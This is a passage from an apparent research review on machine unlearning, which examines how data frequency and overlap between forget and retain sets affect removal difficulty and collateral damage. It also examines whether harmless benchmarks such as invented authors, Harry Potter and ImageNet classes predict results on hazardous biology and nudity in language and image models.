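The share of documents that a safety filter removes, which O'Brien and colleagues report for their filtered models, is not a count of hazardous text either. A filter makes mistakes in both directions, and its designers may accept many false alarms to avoid missing dangerous documents. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would remove

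$$0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02 \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1% of all documents, about 21 times the true share. Fewer than one in 20 of the removed documents would be hazardous.

False alarms can also affect some kinds of text more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a banned-word filter disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. Even with a perfect filter, the number of documents removed would not show how many different facts they contained, because a thousand papers might each describe a different finding or all repeat the same one.

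Without a count of how often hazardous knowledge appears in the training data, researchers can only reason about its parts separately. Some of it is specialist detail that may appear in only a few papers, but this detail rests on ordinary biology, which is probably very common. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the web domains supplying the most text to the Dolma corpus are Google Patents and the sites of two scientific publishers, Nature and Frontiers.

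Tests on celebrities or Harry Potter probably make rare specialist details look harder to remove than they are. These details appear less often in the training data, and a model may also have fewer ways to reach them. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that models connect facts about well-known subjects robustly, while facts about obscure subjects stay tied to the subject's name. Blocking a model's response to a name may therefore remove most access to an obscure fact but leave other ways to reach a famous one.

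Invented authors are more like specialist details in that both have few connections to other knowledge. But Chew and colleagues found that facts added by fine-tuning tend to disappear faster than pretrained ones, so tests on invented authors probably make removal look too easy. The true difficulty may lie between the two kinds of stand-in, which is a reason to use niche historical events. Even so, a detail found in three papers would be far rarer than the typical low-count fact in the OLMo experiment, so applying the OLMo results to such a detail involves some guesswork.

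Unlearning tests are also harder to interpret when the facts are rare. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least and most viewed Wikipedia pages and found that leading models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. A model that fails to state a specialist detail after unlearning may therefore still store it, and may have had trouble recalling it even before unlearning.

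**Common biology** is closer in frequency to facts about celebrities and Harry Potter, and tests on invented authors would again make removing it look too easy. But developers mostly want to keep ordinary biology, so the more important question is how much of it they would lose while removing something else.

Frequent facts may be easy to damage by accident even though they are hard to remove on purpose. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) studied models that learn new facts, and measured a fact's popularity by how many other facts refer to the same answer. Updating popular facts caused more errors elsewhere, and updates to related facts were more likely to corrupt popular facts than obscure ones. If unlearning works similarly, tests on celebrities would overstate the damage from removing an obscure detail, because the celebrity facts being removed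 are popular. Tests with obscure facts in the retain set could understate the damage to ordinary biology. Tests on invented authors could overstate or understate the damage, because the facts to keep are obscure but also fragile.

Researchers could test much of this with existing tools by counting how often the subject and answer of each WMDP question occur together in Dolma, OLMo's training data. They could then apply unlearning to OLMo and check whether the model loses the rarer answers first.

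## Theory and experiments on overlap between removed and kept knowledge

Two facts that are equally common in a model's training data can differ in how hard they are to remove, because they are connected to other knowledge in different ways. Connections within the forget set, the facts a developer wants to remove, mainly affect which of those facts survive. Overlap between the forget set and the retain set, the facts to keep, mainly affects collateral damage. A stand-in could resemble dangerous knowledge in one of these respects but not the other.

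### Ties among the facts to remove

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied connections within the forget set. For each of two subjects, they built a network of people, places and things, linking those that appear together in the source text. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 members and 35,922 links. The network for US senators from 2000 to 2010, based on Wikipedia articles, has 1,550 members and 53,835 links.

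They then gave each question a score for how well connected the names in it are. If $f(n)$ is the number of times the name $n$ appears in the question, and $h(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest of a few central names, the score is

$$\sum_n f(n) \times 0.85^{h(n)}.$$

A question that mentions one central character and one character two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2 \approx 1.72$. A question that mentions more characters, or more central ones, scores higher.

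Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 300 questions about each subject, each in four wordings. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions, which are about well-connected facts, correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The unlearning method WHP (named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*), which trains a model to continue forget-set text in a generic way, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. GA+KL, the penalized form of gradient ascent, made them negative, between $-0.14$ and $-0.25$. The sign changed for both subjects on all four models, which means the models now answered high-scoring questions correctly less often than low-scoring ones.

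Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. If many facts in the forget set depend on the same weights, each step of gradient ascent on one fact also damages the others, and the best-connected facts degrade most. WHP changes the model's answers without directly targeting the stored facts, so the connections that help recall stay in place.

This seems to conflict with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent removes common facts less thoroughly than rare ones, since well-connected names are usually common too. The forget sets may explain the difference, because Krishnan and colleagues removed fairly separate facts, such as capital cities. When unlearning targets a fact and its neighbours together, the connections between them may spread the damage instead of protecting the fact.

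The negative correlations are weak, though. Squaring them shows that the score accounts for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in recall after GA+KL. To test whether the score affects recall, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to change their scores without changing the fact they asked for, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. Raising the score increased the share of correct answers after WHP from 11% to 69%, but reduced it after GA+KL from 13% to 4%. Lowering the score had the opposite effects.

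They treat this as evidence that GA+KL disrupts the stored knowledge. But rewording changes the clues in the question without changing the model's knowledge. The name of a bill may help a model that still has the fact. After GA+KL, the same name may make the question look more like forget-set text, so that the model responds badly whether or not it has the fact. The negative correlation also fits poorly with the results before any rewording, when the GA+KL models answered 37% of the high-scoring questions correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones.

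Even so, the results suggest that the same feature of a forget set can make removal harder with one method and easier with another. TOFU's invented authors probably have few ties to one another, whereas findings within a branch of biology are closely linked. That difference alone could cause a method that outperforms others on the invented authors to lose its advantage on the biology.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

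Many researchers have assumed that overlap between the forget and retain sets worsens collateral damage. Earlier studies tested this by changing the data or the unlearning method, which could have affected the results in other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept both fixed and changed the model.

They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They applied a technique that steers biology text into a small set of weights during 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. They then used three statistical measures of how far apart the models' final-layer activations on biology articles were from those on other articles. All three showed more separation as the share of steps rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

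The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the training text. Articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment were a separate group that the unlearning methods never trained on. The remaining articles were the retain set.

Wybitul and colleagues applied RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularization to every model. Weighted gradient ascent is a form of gradient difference that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The team compared how much error on kept text had risen when error on biology text had risen by 0.4. If the error is measured in natural logarithms, a rise of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct next token in a biology article fell by about a third, since $e^{-0.4} \approx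 0.67$.

| Method | Damage to the retain set in the most separated models | Damage to adjacent subjects in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The evidence is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularization, the differences are small and the error bars overlap. RMU did so little damage to the retain set in every model that a fourfold reduction in that damage is tiny in absolute terms. The model trained with the technique for 20% of steps also did not fit the pattern, because RMU did about as little damage in that model as in the most separated ones.

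RMU's result on adjacent subjects matters most for hazardous biology, because the knowledge most at risk there is ordinary medicine and biology. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage was too small for them to rank the models, and they do not conclude that overlap had no effect.

They also acknowledge that their training technique may have changed more than the degree of overlap. Another likely change is where the network stores the knowledge. The technique gathers biology in a small part of the network, and an unlearning method might do less damage simply because its target is in one place. The team also trained only one model at each level of overlap. The error bars come from repeating the unlearning five times, so they don't show how much two models trained the same way would differ.

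Unlearning the same text on the same subject with weighted gradient ascent did four times as much damage in one model as in others. A stand-in on the right subject can therefore give misleading results if the model stores it more separately from the knowledge being kept than it stores the dangerous knowledge.

### A lower limit on side effects

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that overlap makes some side effects unavoidable. They worked with models that draw a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

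For a concept $c$, such as dogs, take all prompts that lead the model to draw it, and record the activations at one chosen layer and step. These points form the concept's region, $R_c$. Let $R_c^{(\rho)}$ be the same region widened by a distance $\rho$ on all sides. For a target concept $u$, the overlap coefficient is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)},$$

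where vol is volume. So $\kappa$ is the share of the target's widened region that other concepts also occupy. It is 0 if the target shares no space and 1 if it shares all of it.

Two more quantities describe the result of unlearning. The first is $\varepsilon$, an upper limit, for any prompt, on the probability that the unlearned model draws the target. The second is $\gamma$, an upper limit on the average distance by which unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

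$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}.$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can reach $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$ together. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** If activations move by a distance $d$, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L \times d$.
- **Minimum displacement.** Successful unlearning moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta > 0$.
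- **Prompts in the overlap.** Among prompts about other concepts, at least a share $\kappa$ have activations in the space they share with the target.

The proof assumes that the original model draws the target from a target prompt with probability 1. Unlearning lowers this probability to at most $\varepsilon$, a drop of at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the smoothness assumption, the activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The proof then extends this minimum to the whole widened region, including the shared part. At least a fraction $\kappa$ of the other prompts lie in the shared part, and their activations move by at least $\Delta$, so the average movement is at least $\kappa\Delta$. Replacing $\Delta$ with its lowest possible value, $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, gives the bound.

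The displacement $\Delta$ therefore appears in an intermediate result but not in the final formula. The assumption about it adds little, because smoothness already guarantees some movement whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. $\Delta$ is mainly useful for comparing methods, because a method that moves target activations further than necessary has a larger $\Delta$ and so a larger guaranteed side effect $\kappa\Delta$.

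Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at about 0.174 for the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the smallest possible displacement is $0.95/0.174 \approx 5.5$. The bound on $\gamma$ is about 1.5 for a concept with $\kappa = 0.27$ and about 4.9 for one with $\kappa = 0.89$. The proof is valid only if $L$ holds between the original and unlearned models, but they measured $L$ by changing prompts in the original model.

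The assumption about prompts in the overlap is harder to accept. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how much of the target's region is shared, which may be very different from the fraction of other prompts that fall in the shared space. Suppose a model knows 100 other concepts and only five overlap with dogs. Even if every prompt about those five fell in the shared space, they would make up only 5% of the other prompts, although $\kappa$ could be 0.89. The bound is more believable for a target's close neighbours than for everything else the model can draw.

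The theorem also sets a minimum on how much the activations must change, but not on how much the model's drawing must worsen. Smoothness means that a small change in activations can't change the picture much, but a large change in activations may still leave the picture the same, so experiments are needed to show whether the model draws neighbouring concepts less well.

### Castles and dogs

To estimate $\kappa$, Wang and colleagues recorded activations for 50 prompts per concept. They counted how many of the target concept's activations were at least as close to an activation from a neighbouring concept as two typical target activations are to each other. The estimate was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs.

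They then erased each of five concepts with STEREO, an aggressive method that finds indirect ways of bringing the concept back and trains against them. It removed all five almost completely. The neighbour score in the table below is the model's accuracy at drawing related concepts after unlearning, as a percentage of its accuracy before. The table also shows how far the neighbours' activations moved, and $\kappa$ at the layer where they measured this.

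| Erased concept | $\kappa$, main layer | $\kappa$, layer used to measure movement | Movement of neighbours | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.39 | 75.9 | 31.96 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 0.36 | 234.2 | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.61 | 233.4 | 14.71 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 0.91 | 240.9 | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 0.76 | 257.0 | 1.81 |

The theory seems to work well when overlap is measured at the main layer, but this compares overlap at one layer with movement at another. The main-layer coefficient for dogs is 3.3 times that for castles, and the neighbours of dogs moved 3.4 times as far as those of castles. At the layer where the team measured movement, castles overlap with their neighbours slightly more than cats do, yet the neighbours of cats moved three times as far.

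The choice of neighbours also explains part of the difference. The neighbours of dogs are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. A model that can no longer draw any dog must fail on them, so a score of 1.81 is largely a result of successful unlearning. The neighbours of castles include palaces and cathedrals, which a model could reasonably keep.

The relationship is weaker for five further concepts. The average neighbour score across four methods fell only from 65.0 for snakes ($\kappa = 0.37$) to 58.8 for cars ($\kappa = 0.83$). The coefficient also varies with the set-up. For castles, it rises from 0.27 to 0.77 at an earlier step of the drawing process, and it is 0.72 in a newer model, SDXL. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the order of the concepts rather than the exact values.

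Despite these problems, the two cases differ greatly in practice. A developer using STEREO would see about a third of the neighbouring ability survive when removing castles, but almost none when removing dogs. The trade-off wasn't limited to STEREO. None of the 13 methods in the study averaged both above 90% on removing the target and above 80% on preserving its neighbours. If results on one harmless class don't predict results on another, there is little reason to expect either to predict results on a dangerous subject, unless the degree of overlap is similar.

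### The ordinary knowledge closest to the danger

Like CUT, RMU preserved accuracy in college biology but greatly reduced it in introductory virology. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy held up in college computer science but fell sharply in computer security. Virology and computer security are the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge they were removing.

The choice of retain set probably contributed. The team had collected ordinary biology and cybersecurity texts to use as the retain set. While developing CUT, however, they found that it worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since training on similar text could reteach the model what they wanted to remove. They used general Wikipedia text instead, which left the most closely related ordinary knowledge unprotected, as the adjacent subjects were in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment.

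The definition of $\kappa$ helps explain how a method can spare most of biology and still ruin virology. If a small specialist field lies almost entirely inside a much larger one, its overlap coefficient is close to 1, even though most of the larger field is far from the shared part. An average score over all of biology, or all of MMLU, would then show little of the damage.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a question tests knowledge that should be removed or kept. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a common medicine made from a toxin that could also be used as a weapon. If unlearning removes a model's knowledge of the toxin, the model may be unable to answer the medical question, and researchers would have to decide whether that counts as success or as damage.

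### Benchmarks that keep the two sets apart

Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning benchmarks avoid this difficulty by pairing forget and retain sets that are too unlike each other. Their benchmark, BLUR, adds harder tests to four existing benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, a set of Harry Potter questions, and RWKU, which covers 200 famous people. One test combines a question from the forget set with an unrelated one from the retain set in a single prompt. The score is the fraction of the original model's answer to the retain question that appears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's response.

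| Method | Harry Potter, retain question alone | Harry Potter, combined | WMDP, retain question alone | WMDP, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.311 | 0.142 | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| GA+KL | 0.303 | 0.147 | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| NPO | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0.188 | 0.057 |
| NPO+KL | 0.296 | 0.140 | 0.196 | 0.032 |
| SCRUB | 0.256 | 0.104 | 0.334 | 0.104 |

Every method did worse on the combined prompts in both settings, so the harmless benchmark correctly predicted that this kind of failure would occur. It predicted the size of the failure poorly, since scores fell by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 on Harry Potter and about 3 to 6 on WMDP. The methods also ranked differently in the two settings. SCRUB was the worst method on the combined Harry Potter prompts and the best on the combined WMDP prompts, and Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings is $-0.1$. However, the base models differ,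 since the Harry Potter tests used Llama-2-7B and the WMDP tests used Zephyr-7B.

Hu and colleagues report no score for the original model on the combined prompts. That model might also have given a shorter or different answer to the retain question when asked two questions at once, so unlearning may not have caused all of the fall. The combined prompts also differ from the Botox example. In one, a question about a virus comes before a question about a theorem in number theory. A bad answer to the second question shows that the forget-set text disturbed the model, not that virology and number theory share knowledge.

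A test by Hu and colleagues also points to this kind of disturbance. They replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with a term from the WMDP forget set and left the correct answer unchanged. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB hardly changed. RMU's low scores on subjects close to hazardous ones may therefore come partly from a reaction to vocabulary, which a stand-in with different vocabulary would not reveal.

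### Ordinary questions the model can no longer answer

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released. On standard tests it did almost as well as before unlearning, with MMLU accuracy falling only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

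To find questions close to the removed knowledge, the team took keywords from 200 samples of WMDP's biology forget text and had a language model write 1,000 harmless questions around them. They then discarded invalid questions and any that the forget text could help answer, which left 105. Ko and colleagues attribute the low number to the large amount of harmless content in the scientific papers that make up the forget set. Training a model to forget those papers therefore also trains it to forget a good deal of ordinary biology.

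Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade on the 105 questions fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards, and 45.7% of the answers received a 1, the grade for gibberish or fragments. For example, the unlearned model could not answer coherently when asked how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and biochemistry.

The team also trained a model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They kept 75 of these after filtering, and 98.7% of the unlearned model's answers received a 1. The original model averaged 7.7 on the same questions. Because the team selected the questions for producing bad answers, this result shows that an automated search can find such questions, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. The 45.7% figure is a better guide to everyday damage near the removed subject.

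Ko and colleagues found the same type of failure when they used three other methods to remove harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B. The share of nearby harmless questions on which the model got the lowest grade ranged from 32% to 75%, although MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points. A small drop on a general test is therefore weak evidence that unlearning spared knowledge close to the forget set.

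The damage was hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with LLMU, one of the three methods, and trained it further on the questions it now failed. Its answers to these questions improved, but harmful answers returned in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the type of training. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. This kept harmful answers at zero, but after each of three rounds their search found new questions on which 87% to 95% of the answers received the lowest grade. They conclude that developers need to predict which harmless knowledge is at risk before unlearning.

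It may be hard to predict from subject matter alone which other knowledge unlearning will damage. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that removing some entities from a model also degraded its knowledge of others, even when they seemed unrelated, because the model's internal representations of them overlapped.

### Scoring difficulty in advance

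Measuring difficulty before unlearning could help researchers choose a stand-in that is about as hard to remove as the dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest using $\kappa$ in this way for image models. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng and colleagues propose a circuit-based difficulty score for language models.

They first run trial unlearning to find a set of examples that a model forgets easily and a set that it tends to keep, then trace a typical circuit for each set. If $s_E$ and $s_H$ measure how similar a new example's circuit is to the easy and the hard circuit, its difficulty is

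$$\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

An example with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$, so it counts as fairly easy. In the hard examples, the important connections tended to be in deeper layers, closer to the model's output.

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on TOFU by replacing the usual forget set with easier or harder examples from the same benchmark. Averaged over four methods, the forgetting score was 57.8 with the usual set, 61.1 with the easy set and 43.7 with the hard set. The hard set also caused slightly more collateral damage. The choice of examples alone changed the forgetting score by more than 17 points, even though every example was about an invented author, so a single TOFU score partly reflects which authors the experimenter chose to remove.

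No one has yet shown that the score can match a stand-in to dangerous knowledge. Cheng and colleagues tested it only on TOFU and film recommendations. It also requires tracing circuits, which takes a lot of computing. The score has a correlation of $-0.27$ with an earlier score, which measures how much small changes to a model's weights affect its confidence in an example. Examples that look hard by one measure therefore tend to look slightly easier by the other.

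Shah and colleagues built a different kind of predictor. It uses a question's connections, the unlearning method, the model's size and a few other features to estimate whether the model will answer the question correctly. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one it did not, the best version ranked them in the right order about 83% of the time. About a third of the data came from models before any unlearning, which probably made the task easier. When the team trained the predictor on either Harry Potter or the senators and tested it on the other, it transferred only partially, although both subjects are harmless.

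## Comparisons of object classes with unsafe content in image models

Papers on image generators often test the same unlearning method on harmless and unsafe targets. For example, a team shows that its method can stop a model from drawing churches, parachutes or tench (a freshwater fish), then uses it on nudity or violence. The objects often come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so researchers can use existing classifiers to check whether the model still draws them. Because both tests use the same method and usually the same base model, the comparison is cleaner than most comparisons of TOFU with WMDP.

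### The first tests

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) began the practice in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their method, ESD, changes how Stable Diffusion predicts the noise to remove from a picture at each step. Let $\epsilon(x)$ be the noise that the original model predicts in an unfinished picture $x$ without a prompt, and $\epsilon(x,c)$ its prediction when the prompt names the concept $c$. ESD trains the new model to respond to $c$ by predicting

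$$\epsilon(x) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x,c) - \epsilon(x)].$$

The bracket is the difference that naming the concept makes. Subtracting it steers the picture away from the concept, and $\eta$ sets how strongly.

The team removed ten ImageNet classes, one per model, and had a standard classifier name the main object in 500 pictures of each class. On average, the share of pictures recognized as the removed class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, a reduction of 84%. To test the removal of nudity, they used 4,703 prompts from the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) collection, many of which do not mention nudity. Pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, a reduction of 83%.

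The average across object classes would have predicted the nudity result almost exactly, but individual classes would not have. ESD reduced recognition of French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but recognition of churches only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because it tended to remove the crosses and leave the building.

### Whether the ranking holds

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared their method, S-GRACE, with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion v1.4. S-GRACE alternates between searching for leftover traces of a concept and training the model to remove them. The table gives the percentage of pictures generated from ordinary prompts in which a classifier or detector still found the erased concept. The object column averages the results for church, parachute, garbage truck and tench.

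| Method | Objects (%) | Nudity (%) | Violence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 83.5 | 92.3 | 42.6 |
| ESD | 7.0 | 14.0 | 27.0 |
| RECE | 1.5 | 15.5 | – |
| R.A.C.E | 1.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.5 | 7.8 | – |
| Receler | 0.5 | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| S-GRACE | 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

Receler ties for first place on objects and comes last on nudity. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.2. The object test is too easy to separate most of the methods. Each object score is based on 200 pictures, and the five best methods differ by at most two pictures. On nudity, the same five methods fail on between 3 and 38 of 142 pictures.

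Method rankings are more consistent among unsafe targets than between unsafe targets and objects. The four methods with scores for both nudity and violence rank in the same order on each, although violence was much harder to remove. Receler eliminated over 99% of recognizable objects but only 28% of violent pictures. Yin and colleagues also tested robustness to prompts designed to bring a concept back. Most methods did worse on these than on ordinary prompts, and the gap was generally larger for unsafe content than for objects.

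Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, used two kinds of object prompt. Simple prompts ask for a photo of the object by name, such as an airplane. Paraphrased prompts describe the object without naming it, such as a sleek jetliner. Their method subtracts the unwanted concept from the numerical form of the prompt and does not change the model's weights, so it is not unlearning in the strict sense. The object columns below give the percentage of pictures that still contained the target, averaged over ten classes. The last column gives the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in pictures generated from the I2P prompts.

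| Method | Objects, simple prompts (%) | Objects, paraphrased (%) | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.1 | 87.2 | 751 |
| ESD-x | 22.2 | 63.2 | 410 |
| ESD-u | 12.5 | 39.4 | 55 |
| AC | 3.3 | 47.6 | 215 |
| Receler | 2.5 | 10.0 | 159 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 28.2 | 165 |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 13.8 | 123 |

ESD-u is the second-worst method on simple object prompts but the best of the earlier methods on nudity. The coefficient between those two columns is 0.54. Between paraphrased objects and nudity it is 0.75, just short of significance for seven methods. (Receler's counts for individual body parts add up to 120, not 159, but using 120 changes neither coefficient much.)

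The paraphrased prompts probably predict better because they resemble the nudity prompts, which often produce nudity without mentioning it. The two versions of ESD fit this explanation. ESD-x changes only the layers through which the prompt's words influence the image, while ESD-u changes the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity because its effect does not depend on the prompt containing a particular word. A harmless test may therefore be more informative if its prompts do not name the target.

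Semantic Surgery's nudity score should be treated with some caution because Xiong and colleagues credit much of the result to a second step, in which a detector inspects the finished picture and triggers a stronger correction if the concept is still there.

The third comparison, in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026), covers more methods, including two versions of the paper's own method, HiRM. The table again gives the percentage of pictures that still showed the target.

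| Method | Objects (%) | Nudity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiRM-S | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| UCE | 5.7 | 0.89 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 6.0 | 2.02 |
| HiRM-R | 6.8 | 0.96 |
| ESD | 7.9 | 3.78 |
| SalUn | 13.1 | 0.57 |
| EDiff | 13.3 | 0.85 |
| RECE | 15.8 | 0.57 |
| SHS | 19.3 | 0.79 |
| MACE | 32.4 | 1.19 |
| AC (also called CA) | 53.3 | 1.06 |

Across these eleven methods, the coefficient is almost exactly zero. Diff-QuickFix and ESD are among the best at removing objects but among the worst at removing nudity. TraSCE, a twelfth method, had the lowest nudity rate, 0.45%, but suppressed objects poorly.

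This comparison is less controlled than the other two because the object tests use a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on stylized pictures, while the nudity tests use version 1.4. The object results also depend heavily on the benchmark, since MACE left 0.4% of objects in Xiong and colleagues' tests but 32.4% here.

Some disagreement between method rankings is normal even when both targets are harmless, so the mismatch between objects and nudity can't all be due to nudity being unsafe. In *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the cartoon dog Snoopy and the style of Van Gogh from the same model, and scored both by how well the pictures still matched the prompt. MACE ranked second of six methods on Snoopy and fifth on Van Gogh, and the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.31.

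### What makes nudity and violence different targets

An object class such as "garbage truck" has a short name, and it is usually clear whether a picture contains one. Nudity has many synonyms and can appear in an image even when the prompt uses none of them. Gandikota and colleagues removed it using the single word "nudity", while Xiong and colleagues used four terms and Lee and colleagues used nine. A method that suppresses the terms it is given will do better with a longer list, so part of any difference between papers' results comes from the choice of terms.

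Lee and colleagues describe nudity as more abstract than an object because it arises from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of exposed skin. This complicated one version of HiRM, which replaces a concept with a related one. "Painting" is an obvious replacement for "Van Gogh", but nudity has none, so the team had to construct one from pairs of prompts with and without nudity.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, consider benchmarks built on objects and styles to be poorly suited to unsafe content. Three people labelled each of 8,015 generated pictures for nudity, violence and horror. Offensive wording in a prompt was a poor predictor of whether the picture was unsafe. Only 23% of the pictures from one set of highly offensive prompts were unsafe, and seemingly innocent prompts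 sometimes produced unsafe pictures. Methods that retrain the model did worst on horror. The team attributes this to horror's dependence on mood and atmosphere, whereas nudity and violence have concrete signs such as body parts and blood.

### How the detector changes the result

A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses one of 1,000 labels, and the experimenter checks whether it chose "church". Most studies of nudity instead use NudeNet, a detector that marks exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The experimenter must choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. Yin et al. and Lee et al. use 0.45, and Xiong et al. use 0.6.

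The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. Suppose two methods each produce 1,000 pictures. Method A leaves 20 with a score above 0.6, 5 between 0.45 and 0.6, and 5 between 0.3 and 0.45. Method B leaves 10, 20 and 30 in the same ranges. At a threshold of 0.6, B has half as many unsafe pictures as A, with 10 to A's 20. At 0.45, A has slightly fewer, with 25 to B's 30. At 0.3, A has half as many, with 30 to B's 60. This pattern would arise if B made nudity less distinct while A removed it completely from most pictures and left it untouched in a few.

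No published test appears to vary the threshold alone, but results for the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 suggest that measurement choices affect the count. Lee and colleagues found exposed breasts or genitals in 17.8% of pictures from the I2P prompts, or about 837 pictures. With the same model, prompts and categories, Xiong and colleagues counted 336 detections. Their stricter threshold probably explains part of the gap, but different NudeNet versions or image generation settings could also contribute.

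Papers also differ in which body parts they count. Xiong and colleagues' total of 751 includes feet, bellies and armpits. Those three categories made up 74 of the 123 detections that remained after MACE, so MACE would score much better in a paper that counted only breasts, buttocks and genitals.

Replacing the detector can similarly change how methods rank. On a set of difficult prompts, Lee and colleagues had a general image-and-text model rate the safety of each picture from 1 to 5. TraSCE fell from fifth of 13 with NudeNet to eighth with this model, and MACE rose from sixth to fourth.

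Chen and colleagues compared several detectors with their human labels and chose a model that answers questions about a picture. With it, they found that ESD-u reduced unsafe pictures by only about 5%, whereas Gandikota and colleagues reported an 83% reduction in nudity. The detector is one of several differences between the studies. Chen and colleagues also targeted 14 keywords at once, covering violence and horror as well as nudity. They suspect that ESD-u needs settings adjusted to each concept.

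This problem is less visible with object classifiers. If a picture contains a church and a large car, and the classifier labels it as a car, the church counts as successfully removed. But the same error affects every paper that uses that classifier, so it distorts comparisons between methods less.

### Removing one kind of fish

Tests on classifiers don't require anyone to judge pictures, because the experimenter already knows the correct label. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, arranged in 20 broad groups of five. They tried to make a classifier forget "aquarium fish" while still recognizing the other four classes in the fish group.

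Most methods could not make the model forget one class while keeping similar ones. DELETE cut accuracy on unseen pictures of aquarium fish from 90% to 0.7%, but it also cut accuracy on the four other fish classes from 80% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the 95 classes outside the fish group fell only from 85.3% to 82.1%. Average accuracy over all 99 classes that the model was meant to keep therefore fell by only about 6 points, so the average alone doesn't show that the model lost almost all its accuracy on the other fish.

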